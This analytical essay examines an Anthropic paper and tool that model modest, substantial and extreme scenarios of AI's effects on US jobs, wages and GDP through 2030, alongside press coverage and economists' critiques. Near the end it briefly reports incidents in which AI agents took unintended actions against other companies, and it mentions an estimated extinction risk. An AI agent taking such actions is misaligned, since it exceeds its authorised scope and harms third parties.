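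The Daily Economy's *What 122 Universal Basic Income Experiments Actually Show* cites a review of local pilots as evidence that a basic income does little to raise employment. That objection is weaker in the extreme scenario, where the payments would be meant to replace income from jobs that no longer exist. Edwards, in *AI anxiety won't be eased by universal basic income*, prefers a new program for the unemployed, which would direct money to the people with the largest losses.

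Bruenig (2026), in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, thinks no new kind of program is needed. Most Americans already have no job, because they are children, retired or caring for someone, and governments support many of them with pensions, health care and schooling. More productive technology should make this support easier to pay for. It would give the economy more resources, but in the footnote case little of the gain would be left after compensating the losers.

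### Changing what AI does

In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed an open letter urging action before AI transforms the economy. Korinek was one of its four organizers, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). The signatories want incentives and institutions that steer AI "in a direction that complements humans", but the letter doesn't mention transfers. In the model, that direction means a lower automation share and more new tasks. The earlier case, in which capable AI mostly assists people, shows the possible benefit. GDP is lower than with the extreme settings, but workers earn more without redistribution.

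Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reports the main disagreement. Daron Acemoglu, who signed the letter, wants steering to be "a first priority" because he thinks the pursuit of AGI amounts to an agenda for displacing people. John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution objects that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing", and is glad that nobody steered the steam engine. Mordecai Kurz, who also signed, told Guggenheim (2026) in *AI & Tech Brief* that the letter was too weak because it set no principle for governments to follow. The model can't settle this argument because its automation share is an assumption, and it includes no policy that could change that share.

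Other economists want to protect jobs rather than compensate for their loss. Sperling (2026), who advised Presidents Clinton and Obama, argues in *On AI* that the goal should be full employment, and criticizes plans for a basic income or an "AI dividend" that pay everyone equally, whether or not they have lost work. Baker (2026), in *On the Money*, doubts that an AI productivity boom is coming, and notes that productivity grew about 3 percent a year from 1947 to 1973 without mass unemployment. He credits this to institutions that spread the gains widely. But by Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates, new tasks for people roughly kept pace with automation in those decades, whereas the scenarios assume at most half as many. If the scenarios are right about that, the same institutions would have to deal with more displacement.

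## What the data can say about which scenario is under way

Korinek and colleagues argue that economists can potentially measure every input in the model, so new data should show which of the three scenarios the United States is in. "Today, none of the three can be ruled out," they write. AI use has grown quickly while the labor market has changed little, which they say could mean either that AI's effects will stay small or that a much larger change is only beginning. They think the answer may become clearer within a year or two.

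According to Anthropic, some economists who read the draft thought the extreme scenario was better treated as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest scenario understated what was already visible in the data.

### Why GDP, pay and unemployment are slow to tell

If workers change jobs instantly, the paper's formulas give GDP growth during 2026 of 2.2 percent in the modest scenario, 2.7 percent in the substantial one and 3.8 percent in the extreme one. Other changes in the economy can easily hide differences of this size. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that the labor force shrank by 1 million over the year to November, while the model assumes growth of 0.33 percent a year. By the earlier growth accounting, that difference lowers GDP growth by about half a point, compared with the 0.7 points that AI adds in the substantial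 scenario.

Pay is also a poor test of which scenario is under way. Hourly wages rose 3 percent over the same year and prices rose 3.7 percent, so real pay fell by about 0.7 percent. It would have risen by 1.67 percent on the no-AI path, and the average wage is above that path in all three scenarios. The gap of 2.4 points between actual real pay growth and the no-AI path in a single year is larger than AI's whole effect on the average wage by 2030 in the substantial scenario.

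Unemployment responds later still. By the paper's formulas, even if nobody displaced by AI had found other work, unemployment in January 2027 would be only about 0.2, 0.4 or 0.9 percentage points higher than without AI, depending on the scenario.

The inputs are better early tests because researchers can measure them without first separating AI's effects from those of interest rates, immigration or inflation. But two of the inputs each start at the same value in every scenario, so they also take time to differ between scenarios. The figures below are calculated from the paper's formulas.

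| Percent | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive work AI can affect, January 2027 | 24 | 25 | 30 |
| Cognitive work AI can affect, January 2028 | 26 | 32 | 47 |
| Diffusion share, January 2027 | 11 | 13 | 14 |
| Diffusion share, January 2028 | 14 | 19 | 25 |
| Cost saved on each instance, January 2027 | 26 | 31 | 39 |
| Cost saved on each instance, January 2028 | 26 | 32 | 45 |
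| Automation share, both dates | 50 | 75 | 90 |

### What AI can do

The clearest recent change is in capability. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. An agent's score is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at launch scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

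The odds of success, meaning the ratio of successes to failures, improved 27-fold in 13 months. The extreme scenario only requires the equivalent odds for the affected mass to double each year. Taken alone, this result supports the extreme scenario's assumption about capability and is evidence against the modest scenario's.

The index doesn't measure the affected mass, though, so the model can't use 41.3 percent in its place. Freelance projects usually come with written instructions and end in a finished product, which makes them easier to hand to an AI than the work of a manager who has to know her staff and clients. The index may therefore overstate how much cognitive work AI can do. It may also understate that amount, because a project counts as a failure even if the agent did nine tenths of its tasks well, and because the affected mass includes tasks where AI only helps. Scores on a single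 test also tend to rise quickly once AI can handle its typical items, and progress on other work may be slower.

If six projects in ten fall short and the client can't tell in advance which ones, someone has to check all ten. The checking offsets part of the saving from using AI and keeps people involved in work that the AI appears to do alone.

A high capability score also doesn't show that anyone will use the AI. In the interview that Michigan Public carried, Korinek said that AI able to do amazing things has no economic impact if nobody uses it. Suppose AI reaches the extreme scenario's affected mass of 0.50 by 2030, but the diffusion share rises only to the modest scenario's 0.20. AI would then do 10 percent of task instances, less than in the substantial scenario. Many economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expect something like this, and capability scores can't show whether they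 are right.

### How much people use it

No one publishes a diffusion share, so the best available test is whether AI use reported in surveys grows at the rate a scenario requires. In the most recent Census Bureau figure that Korinek and colleagues use, from late 2025, 18 percent of firms used AI. If the odds that a firm uses AI grow as fast as the odds in each scenario's diffusion curve, the share of firms using AI should change as follows.

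| Firms using AI, percent | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Late 2026 | 22 | 27 | 32 |
| Late 2027 | 26 | 38 | 49 |

These figures, calculated from the paper's curves, give a rough standard for judging each new Census release. An adoption rate near 22 percent in late 2026 would favor the modest scenario, and a rate above 30 percent would favor the extreme one. From 2023 to 2025, adoption grew at close to the substantial scenario's pace.

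A count of users misses growth in how much each user relies on AI, and it will miss more once most large firms use AI for something. The payments company Ramp bases its AI index on what businesses pay for, so a firm that buys a subscription and rarely uses it still counts as a user. Spending per employee would be closer to what the model needs, but it also changes with the price of AI and the amount of computing each task takes.

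Measuring the diffusion share itself would require asking workers how many times they did a task in the past week and how many of those times they used AI. The Census Bureau's AI supplement already asks about workers' tasks, so this would be a modest addition.

### How much it saves

Field studies are unlikely to distinguish between the modest and substantial scenarios soon. In January 2027, AI saves 26 percent of the cost of an instance in the modest scenario and 31 percent in the substantial one. Time savings in the randomized trials described earlier ranged from 14 to 56 percent across tasks and workers, so a study's result depends far more on which tasks and workers it covers than on which scenario is under way.

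The change in savings from one year to the next is more informative. Savings don't grow in the modest scenario, but they grow by 0.10 log points a year in the extreme scenario. Repeating the same experiment with successive AI models would measure this growth directly and cancel out much of the variation between tasks. Experiments with this design found that each year of model progress cut task time by 8 percent, which is close to the extreme scenario's rate. However, they timed individual tasks, and a firm may gain less than its workers do.

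*Writing code vs. shipping code* (2026), by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Luming Yang, compares generations of coding tools and is the newest study that Korinek and colleagues cite for the gain. The speed of writing code can differ greatly from the speed of shipping it. If programmers write code twice as fast but the same few colleagues still have to review it before release, customers get little more software than before.

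National productivity statistics should eventually show any gain that reaches customers. TFP grows by about 1.1 percent during 2027 in the modest scenario, 1.4 percent in the substantial scenario and 2.7 percent in the extreme scenario under the paper's formulas. A single year's figure could plausibly help identify the extreme scenario, but not distinguish the other two from each other.

### Whether it replaces people

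Unlike the affected mass and the diffusion share, the automation share is constant within each scenario, so its value already differs between scenarios today. If researchers could establish that AI now does half of its task instances without a worker, the extreme scenario's 90 percent would be wrong for the present, though it might still be right for 2030.

Existing records don't establish how often AI replaces a paid worker. In Anthropic's Economic Index, chat use fits the modest scenario and API use fits the substantial one, but neither figure measures replacement, for the reasons given earlier. The Remote Labor Index suggests that full automation is becoming possible for more projects, which would make replacement more common, but clients might still prefer to have a freelancer use the AI.

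Korinek and colleagues' list of what economists can measure includes the share of tasks AI can do, the share of firms using it, the gain per task and how long displaced workers search for a job. It omits the automation share and the reinstatement ratio, the two assumptions that produce nearly three quarters of the extreme scenario's displacement. The reinstatement ratio is especially hard to measure in real time, because a new kind of work may exist for years before official job descriptions include it.

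Nor will there be quick evidence on job search, because the government's next survey of displaced workers isn't due until January 2028.

### The labor market at the end of 2026

US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, though analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. But the unemployment rate fell from 4.1 to 4.0 percent because about 178,000 people left the labor force.

The model's unemployment rate seems to leave out people who have never had a job, so the November rate has to leave them out too before the two can be compared. If their number hasn't changed since 2025, the adjusted November rate is about 3.6 percent. That is lower than the model's rate of 3.8 percent without AI, so unemployment shows no sign of displacement and is most consistent with the modest scenario.

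But the shrinking labor force makes the unemployment rate look better. If the million people had stayed and looked for work without finding it, the official rate would be about 4.6 percent. Some may have given up on finding a job, but retirement and lower immigration would also reduce the labor force. The model can't be used to separate these causes, because it assumes that nobody leaves the labor force because of AI.

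The fall in payrolls is even weaker evidence. Monthly changes in 2026 ranged from a loss of 156,000 jobs in February to a gain of 214,000 in March (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November*). The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the October gain at 165,000 (*The Employment Situation*, 2026), but a month later it lowered its figures for September and October by a combined 78,000.

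The industries that lost jobs in November don't fit the model either. Rainey reports that leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs and transportation and warehousing lost 13,000. Most jobs in those industries are in the occupations that AI doesn't directly affect, which gain workers in the model. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) instead links the weak hiring to high interest rates and inflation.

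Figures for a whole year fit the model somewhat better. In July 2026 total payrolls were 0.2 percent higher than a year earlier, according to Nevada Workforce's *US Economic Summary*. Employment had grown by 0.7 percent in construction but fallen by 3.3 percent in the information industry and 1.4 percent in finance. Information and finance together lost 223,000 jobs. By the paper's formulas, the number of cognitive jobs would have fallen over that year, relative to the labor force, by about 270,000 in the substantial scenario and about 75,000 in the modest one.

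This is not enough to conclude that the substantial scenario is under way. Cognitive workers are spread across every industry, and professional and business services were adding jobs in October. The information industry had already shrunk far below its peak of 3.7 million jobs. Finance employment fell from a record high, and high interest rates reduce demand for mortgages and for the people who process them.

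Unemployment by occupation is closer to what the model describes. The rate for managers and professionals was 2.5 percent in March 2026, up from 2.3 percent a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed and unemployed people by occupation, not seasonally adjusted*. A rise that small fits any of the scenarios and could just as well be survey noise.

### Layoffs, call centers and young workers

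Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is less than 3 percent of the 7.4 million displaced workers in the government's survey for 2023 to 2025. The count depends on what companies choose to announce. Executives may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, because that sounds better than blaming falling sales, or they may avoid mentioning AI for fear of bad publicity.

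AI causes layoffs only in the extreme scenario, and not until about the start of 2028. Until then, a low number of AI layoffs is consistent with all three scenarios, so even a perfectly accurate count would be of little help in distinguishing the modest scenario from the other two.

AI is also creating jobs through data center construction, and Anthropic acknowledges that the model doesn't include this extra demand. Goldman estimates that construction work tied to data centers is 319,000 jobs above its trend, more than the layoffs companies have blamed on AI. This construction can hide displacement in total employment figures while it continues, and displacement would look worse if it stopped.

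Call center jobs are among the most exposed to AI. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) puts worldwide call center employment 5.3 percent below its peak in December 2023. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. A fall of that size is compatible with the modest or the substantial scenario. The extreme scenario would probably bring a steeper fall before long.

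AI may not be the only cause. Companies have been moving customers to websites and apps for years, and call centers expanded unusually fast during the pandemic. In the Philippines, the industry association says its firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025 (The Straits Times, *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?*, 2026).

What happens to the workers who leave is as informative as the decline itself. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, half of those who left found other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. The model counts these as cognitive occupations too and has no pay cut for moves between them. If the same happens in the United States, unemployment and the average wage in cognitive occupations may both leave out much of the harm to these workers.

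The strongest evidence that AI is already reducing employment is the payroll study described earlier, which found a 19 percent shortfall among 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations. This group is a small part of the workforce, so the figure doesn't by itself point to the extreme scenario. If people of that age hold one in twenty exposed jobs, and exposed jobs are half of all cognitive jobs, the shortfall amounts to about 0.5 percent of cognitive employment. The paper's formulas put the loss by mid-2026 at 0.3 percent in the modest scenario, 0.5 percent in the substantial and 0.8 percent in the extreme, so this estimate is too rough to show which scenario is under way.

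Other studies, such as the SIEPR review discussed earlier, find little or no effect. Korinek and colleagues call the evidence on starting wages in exposed occupations mixed, citing José Azar and co-authors' *AI is already eroding wages* (2025) and a paper by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard first circulated as *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. These results can all be true if employers have hired fewer beginners but kept their existing staff. Comparing all exposed workers with all others would then show almost no difference.

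### What 2027 should show

The extreme scenario is the easiest to test, and that may be possible sooner than the paper's remark about divergence after 2027 suggests. By a rough calculation from the paper's formulas, GDP grows by 6 or 7 percent during 2027 in that scenario, compared with 3.3 percent in the substantial one and 2.2 percent in the modest one. Cognitive employment would fall by about 230,000 a month. Other occupations would absorb some of those workers, but monthly losses that large would stand out even against the swings of 2026. If neither the growth nor the job losses have appeared by early 2028, the economy will be behind the extreme scenario's schedule, although a later and steeper rise in AI use could still lead to a similar outcome after 2030.

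Telling the modest and substantial scenarios apart will take longer. During 2027, cognitive employment grows by about 20,000 a month in the modest scenario and shrinks by about 30,000 a month in the substantial one. That difference of 50,000 a month is smaller than the gap between November's payroll figure and the forecasts. Over the year it adds up to 600,000 jobs, which might show up in surveys by occupation, but only if nothing else changed the mix of occupations.

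## Press coverage and economists' objections

The press gave the extreme scenario more attention than the other two. It supplied the headlines for Euronews' *Anthropic says AI could bring both 15% growth and mass unemployment* (2026) and, a month later, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Model Puts U.S. GDP at $44.4 Trillion in Extreme AI Scenario* (2026). NPR described the two ends of the range and skipped the substantial scenario, although it is closest to the survey's median result. NPR's statement that GDP would grow at more than seven times its current pace is true of the last twelve months of the extreme scenario.

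Jack Clark told NPR that he expects AI to become "really, really good" but to spread through the economy more slowly than people think. In the model, that corresponds to a large affected mass and a small diffusion share. None of the three scenarios has this combination.

Brown, who writes for Axios, covered all three scenarios, giving the share of work AI does and the gain in GDP for each, and an unemployment rate for the two larger ones. She compared the substantial scenario to the internet and electricity arriving at once, whereas Anthropic says only that AI would have a bigger impact than the internet or the railroad. Nolan (2026) also covered all three in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, for Fortune, and added the most criticism. She reported that Ramp's measure of the share of US businesses paying for AI rose only 0.4 percentage points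 in August, to 56.1 percent. She concluded that the data so far seemed to point to "a slower, stranger version of the internet age".

### Errors in the coverage

The most consequential mistake was to treat 15 percent as the average growth rate in the extreme scenario. 鲍 (2026) made this mistake in *Anthropic又发文*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. If GDP grew 15 percent every year from mid-2026, it would be 63 percent larger by the start of 2030, but in the extreme scenario it is 40 percent larger. The summary above the article also says GDP doubles in the substantial scenario, while the article correctly says the growth rate doubles.

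Nolan wrote that AI in the extreme scenario creates essentially no new jobs to replace those it takes. Anthropic made the narrower claim that AI creates essentially no new *knowledge tasks*. Other occupations add jobs equal to about 5 percent of the labor force.

Gizmodo joked about a 30 percent unemployment rate, which appears in none of the scenarios. Even with very rigid pay, the paper's highest figure is 24 percent, for cognitive workers only. The 30 percent may come from someone's own settings in the tool.

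### Amodei's warning and the extreme scenario

Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) noted that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. He first gave the warning in a May 2025 interview with Axios, in which he put unemployment at 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. The extreme scenario only partly matches this forecast, and Korinek and colleagues don't list the forecast among the works that the scenario resembles.

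| | Amodei | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, percent | 10 to 20 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 11.9 |
| White-collar jobs lost, percent | 50 of entry-level jobs | 0.5 of all | 3.9 of all | 21.5 of all |
| GDP growth, percent a year | 10 to 15 | 2.4 | 5.4 | 15.4 |

His five-year period ends in May 2030, so it fits the model's timeframe. Only the extreme scenario reaches his range for unemployment, and only near the low end of it. That scenario is also the only one that matches the growth rates he gave separately in 2026.

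His forecast for jobs is probably milder than the extreme scenario. The model doesn't distinguish entry-level jobs from others, but if they make up a fifth of cognitive jobs, losing half of them would reduce cognitive employment by 10 percent, which is between the substantial and extreme scenarios. Unemployment would rise only to about 10 percent, even if nobody who lost a job found another. It would reach the upper part of his range only if many experienced workers lost their jobs too.

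Fortune reported in July 2026 that Peter McCrory, one of the paper's authors, agrees with Amodei that early-career workers in highly exposed jobs are the most vulnerable, but doesn't expect disruption on the scale or timetable Amodei has forecast. McCrory accepted that standard economic models allow for something like a singularity if AI automates innovation itself.

### Who would buy the extra output

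The model calculates what the economy can produce and assumes that someone buys it. Nolan objected that people who lose their jobs spend less, which reduces sales and leads to more job losses. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't produce a feedback in which disruption "depresses demand and amplifies its own labor-market consequences".

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas worked out how bad the problem could get, beginning with an island where 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts using equipment that belongs to 10 owners. Each owner wants no more than 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. If machines take over both jobs, the workers earn nothing, so they can't buy anything. The machines could produce 10,000 items a day, but the owners want at most 200.

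His formula for a whole economy, in which firms produce only what people want to buy, is

output = baseline spending / (1 − c)

where c is the part of each extra dollar of income that people spend. In his example, workers spend 90 cents of an extra dollar and owners spend 20. With a labor share of 60 percent, the average is 62 cents, so baseline spending of 38 gives an output of 38/0.38 = 100. If the labor share collapses to 5 percent, the average drops to 23.5 cents. Even if lower prices raise baseline spending to 40, output falls to 40/0.765, or about 52.

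Pay holds up much better than that in the paper's extreme scenario. Workers together earn about as much as they would without AI, and owners of capital earn 81 percent more. With Imas's spending rates, consumption would rise by about 6 percent of no-AI GDP, while output would rise by 32 percent. Other spending would have to buy the remaining 26 percent, about a fifth of the scenario's GDP.

In the scenario, investment more than fills the gap. The extra capital takes around half of GDP a year to build, as calculated earlier, so during construction the economy would have too much demand rather than too little. But companies build data centers only if they expect customers. Imas added investment to his example and found that, after the collapse in pay, it would have to rise from 15 percent of output to over 50 percent to keep output from falling, which he considers unrealistic. The demand objection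 is therefore close to the earlier doubt about capital, because the extreme scenario depends on investors for both demand and machines.

Interest rates could help show which problem is developing. In the extreme scenario, capital is scarce and its net return rises from 6.5 to 8.3 percent. In Imas's account, owners save more than firms want to invest, so interest rates fall until they can't fall any further.

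Imas thinks AI will probably not shrink the economy, because the labor share would have to fall very far, people have always found new things to want, and governments would probably respond with more social insurance or a public fund that gives everyone a stake in capital. But he thinks weak demand could hold growth toward the low end of current forecasts. He also discusses a slower danger, modeled by Seth Benzell and colleagues, in which automation lowers wages, workers save less, and later generations inherit less capital, though this would hardly matter by 2030.

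Weak demand would also affect workers whose jobs AI can't do. In the extreme scenario, electricians and cooks earn a third more because demand for their work rises in a richer economy. If laid-off office workers put off renovations and stop eating out, those raises will be smaller, and there will be fewer openings for people who need to change occupation.

### Whether growth above 10 percent is plausible

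The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas published their case against double-digit growth on the same day as the tool. They argue that such growth requires five conditions to hold at once, and that some of them probably won't. They don't dispute that AI is improving very fast, or that growth could explode in theory. They show that even an undergraduate textbook model can produce an explosion, because the number of workers no longer limits growth once machines replace labor. The table compares the five conditions with the extreme scenario.

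| Condition | In the paper's extreme scenario |
|---|---|
| Automation is fast and covers the whole economy | Assumed, but only for cognitive work |
| People keep spending heavily on what AI automates | Not required; spending shifts toward work that people still do |
| Customers buy the output, and firms invest to produce it | Assumed |
| AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy economic value | Assumed |
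| AI automates research and makes technology advance explosively | Not required in the equations, though it may be needed to reach the assumed gain per instance |

The extreme scenario thus reaches 15 percent without the second condition and, formally, without the fifth. Moll and Imas seem to overstate their case by requiring all five. Sustaining very fast growth for a decade requires more than reaching it for one year, because a large one-time gain can produce a high growth rate while it arrives.

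Moll and Imas suggest thinking about how rich people will be instead of how fast the economy will grow. An economy growing 4.7 percent a year doubles in 15 years, while one growing 16.6 percent a year becomes ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30. By this test the extreme scenario looks less extreme. If growth fell back to 2 percent at the start of 2030, GDP in mid-2041, 15 years after the scenario begins, would be about 76 percent higher than in mid-2026. That is an average of 3.8 percent a year, slightly less than Moll and Imas's own baseline of 4 to 5 percent.

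The disagreement about 2030 is therefore mostly about speed. The extreme scenario requires firms to reorganize their work and investors to pay for the equipment within three and a half years. Moll and Imas expect a gain at least as large to take much longer. The investment evidence described earlier supports their view.

Moll has also bet money on his view. In the wager mentioned earlier, agreed in August 2026, he put up $40,000 and Andrew Ho put up $200,000 against a total of $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill and two others (Marginal Revolution, *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, 2026). Growth counts only from the previous peak in GDP per person, so a rebound from a recession wouldn't win the bet.

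Others consider explosive growth more plausible than most economists do. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argued that an economy can add AI workers the way it adds machines, which it can't do with human workers, and that more workers also produce more ideas. Doubling the resources put in could then more than double output. They considered nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and concluded that none decisively rules out growth about ten times as fast as today's.

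Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, reported that growth in Epoch AI's GATE model passes 20 percent a year once AI automates about 30 percent of tasks. In the extreme scenario of *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, AI does 27 percent of tasks on its own and growth reaches 15.4 percent, which is almost cautious by GATE's standards. GATE also supports much larger investments in AI than companies make now, and Moll and Imas doubt that anyone would finance them.

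Asterisk Magazine's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that technologists and economists differ more in their starting beliefs than in their beliefs about AI, and that they stay far apart even when they have an incentive to find common ground. In an article that 冷眸 published in Chinese translation, Charles Jones, one of the paper's authors, notes that US GDP per person has grown about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through electricity, semiconductors and the internet. Anyone who starts from that record, as many economists do, needs strong evidence to expect 15 percent growth. But the record includes no technology that could do most cognitive work, so it can't show how such a technology would affect growth. Jones thinks growth could exceed 5 percent if, over decades, AI automates nearly all of the economy's weak links.

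### Criticisms that reviewers left open

Anthropic lists several criticisms from the economists who read the draft. It labels the tool version 1.0 and plans to address many of them in later versions. One criticism is that the extreme scenario works better as a thought experiment. This matters most to anyone planning around the scenario's numbers, because a planning scenario should be attainable as well as show how the parts of an economy would interact, and the required investment makes it doubtful that this one is. The scenario's 11.9 percent unemployment rate also depends heavily on a search discount that nobody has been able to measure.

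Other reviewers thought the modest scenario understates what is already visible. The rapid growth of AI use, described earlier, supports them, but the productivity data don't. Apollo's chief economist wrote in October that AI had delivered "zero financial payoff" to American companies outside technology and that there were still no signs of it in productivity growth, according to Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026). This fits the modest scenario but doesn't count against the others, because by the paper's formula AI had raised productivity by only 0.25 to 0.4 percent in total by mid-2026 in all three scenarios, too little to see in national statistics.

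The reviewers also objected that the model doesn't track individual workers. An unemployment rate of 11.9 percent could mean that everyone is out of work for about six weeks of the year, or that the same 11.9 percent of people are out of work all year. The second is far more harmful because long unemployment uses up savings and makes skills obsolete. The low chance of finding a job in the extreme scenario suggests something closer to this second case, but the model can't show how many people would be unemployed for years.

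### Robots, crashes, politics and catastrophe

Korinek and colleagues also leave out several forces that could change the results. The table gives the likely direction of each force's effect by 2030, based on judgment rather than calculation.

| Force left out of the model | GDP | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| Lower spending by people who lose their jobs | Lower | Higher |
| Demand from data center construction | Higher while it lasts | Lower while it lasts |
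| Capable robots | Higher | Higher |
| A crash in AI investment | Lower | Higher |
| Political limits on AI | Lower | Probably lower |
| Cyberattacks or a larger catastrophe | Lower | Unclear |

Robots would undermine the model's division between occupations the most. In the extreme scenario, electricians and cooks earn more because they are scarce, and their occupations take in displaced office workers. If robots did a tenth of the work in these other occupations, they would be doing 3.8 percent of the economy's labor tasks. By the paper's first-order formula, that alone would reduce the labor share by about two percentage points. But manufacturers would have to build and install the robots, which limits how much could happen by 2030.

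A financial crash could bring both higher unemployment and lower GDP, an outcome the three scenarios don't include. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech’s Spending?* (2026) warns that big technology companies' $1 trillion bet on AI could become history's largest misallocation of capital unless productivity nearly triples. Falling prices add to the risk because they leave less revenue per token to repay investors, though they also make AI more profitable to use. According to Nolan, the price businesses paid for a million tokens (the pieces of text AI companies charge for) fell 41 percent between March and September, to $0.68. If investors stopped financing data centers, AI would spread more slowly, and construction workers would lose jobs before many office workers did.

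Brown mentions two forms of political resistance, opposition to data centers and demands to pause AI development. They could have opposite effects on pay. A pause would slow the displacement of workers. Blocking data centers while companies kept automating would make computing power scarce, and scarce capital can push the average wage below what it would be without AI, as shown earlier.

Gizmodo criticized Anthropic for leaving out the possibility that AI kills everyone. The night before the paper appeared, three of the company's researchers had publicly put that risk at more than 10 percent within a decade. The omission is defensible in a model of wages and output, but every result depends on the assumption that no such disaster happens. Smaller incidents could also affect the results. Nolan suggests that recent ones, in which AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI took unintended actions against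 other companies, may have damaged trust in AI enough to slow its adoption, which would mean a lower diffusion share in the model.

### An AI company modeling its own product

When Amodei gave his warning in 2025, CNN (2025) called him a salesman with an interest in making his product seem inevitable and frighteningly powerful. A year later he sounded more optimistic, saying companies could use AI to do more with the same resources instead of cutting staff. Fortune (2026) suggested in May that either he had changed his mind or the alarm had become too damaging to the company. If commercial interest can explain both alarm and reassurance, it is little help in predicting which way the company's economists would lean. It is more useful to look at the choices left to their judgment.

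Anyone can check the model's mathematics, so the Anthropic Institute had little room to bias the results there. It had more room in choosing the inputs, particularly those based on records of Claude use, because outsiders can't examine the underlying conversations.

The outside review is a real but limited safeguard. Anthropic names 18 economists who commented on the draft, including Daron Acemoglu, whose own estimate of AI's effect is far smaller than the substantial scenario's, and Moll, who has bet against explosive growth. Their comments changed the model. For example, several noted that wages in exposed and unexposed occupations might diverge, and the scenarios now include this. But no independent editor could reject the paper, as one could in journal review. Anthropic also summarizes the open criticisms without attributing them, so readers can't tell who raised which one or how serious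 they thought it was.

McCrory's and Jones's records give some further reassurance. McCrory has disagreed with his chief executive in public. Jones's cautious article on AI and growth was already in proofs when Anthropic first contacted him about a job, according to the author's note that 冷眸 translated. Critics can have interests too. Moll stands to lose $40,000 if growth explodes, and Imas is director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, a competitor, as he discussed on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Both say they wrote their essay in a personal capacity.

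The choice of scenarios is more questionable than the equations. In Anthropic's three public scenarios, severe job losses occur only when the country is also about a third richer, so the problem looks like how to share a very large gain. The same equations can produce heavy losses with moderate growth. In the footnote case described earlier, GDP rises 7.2 percent, and compensating cognitive workers would take 84 percent of the gain. Korinek and colleagues report that case in the paper, but Anthropic does not mention it in the tool.
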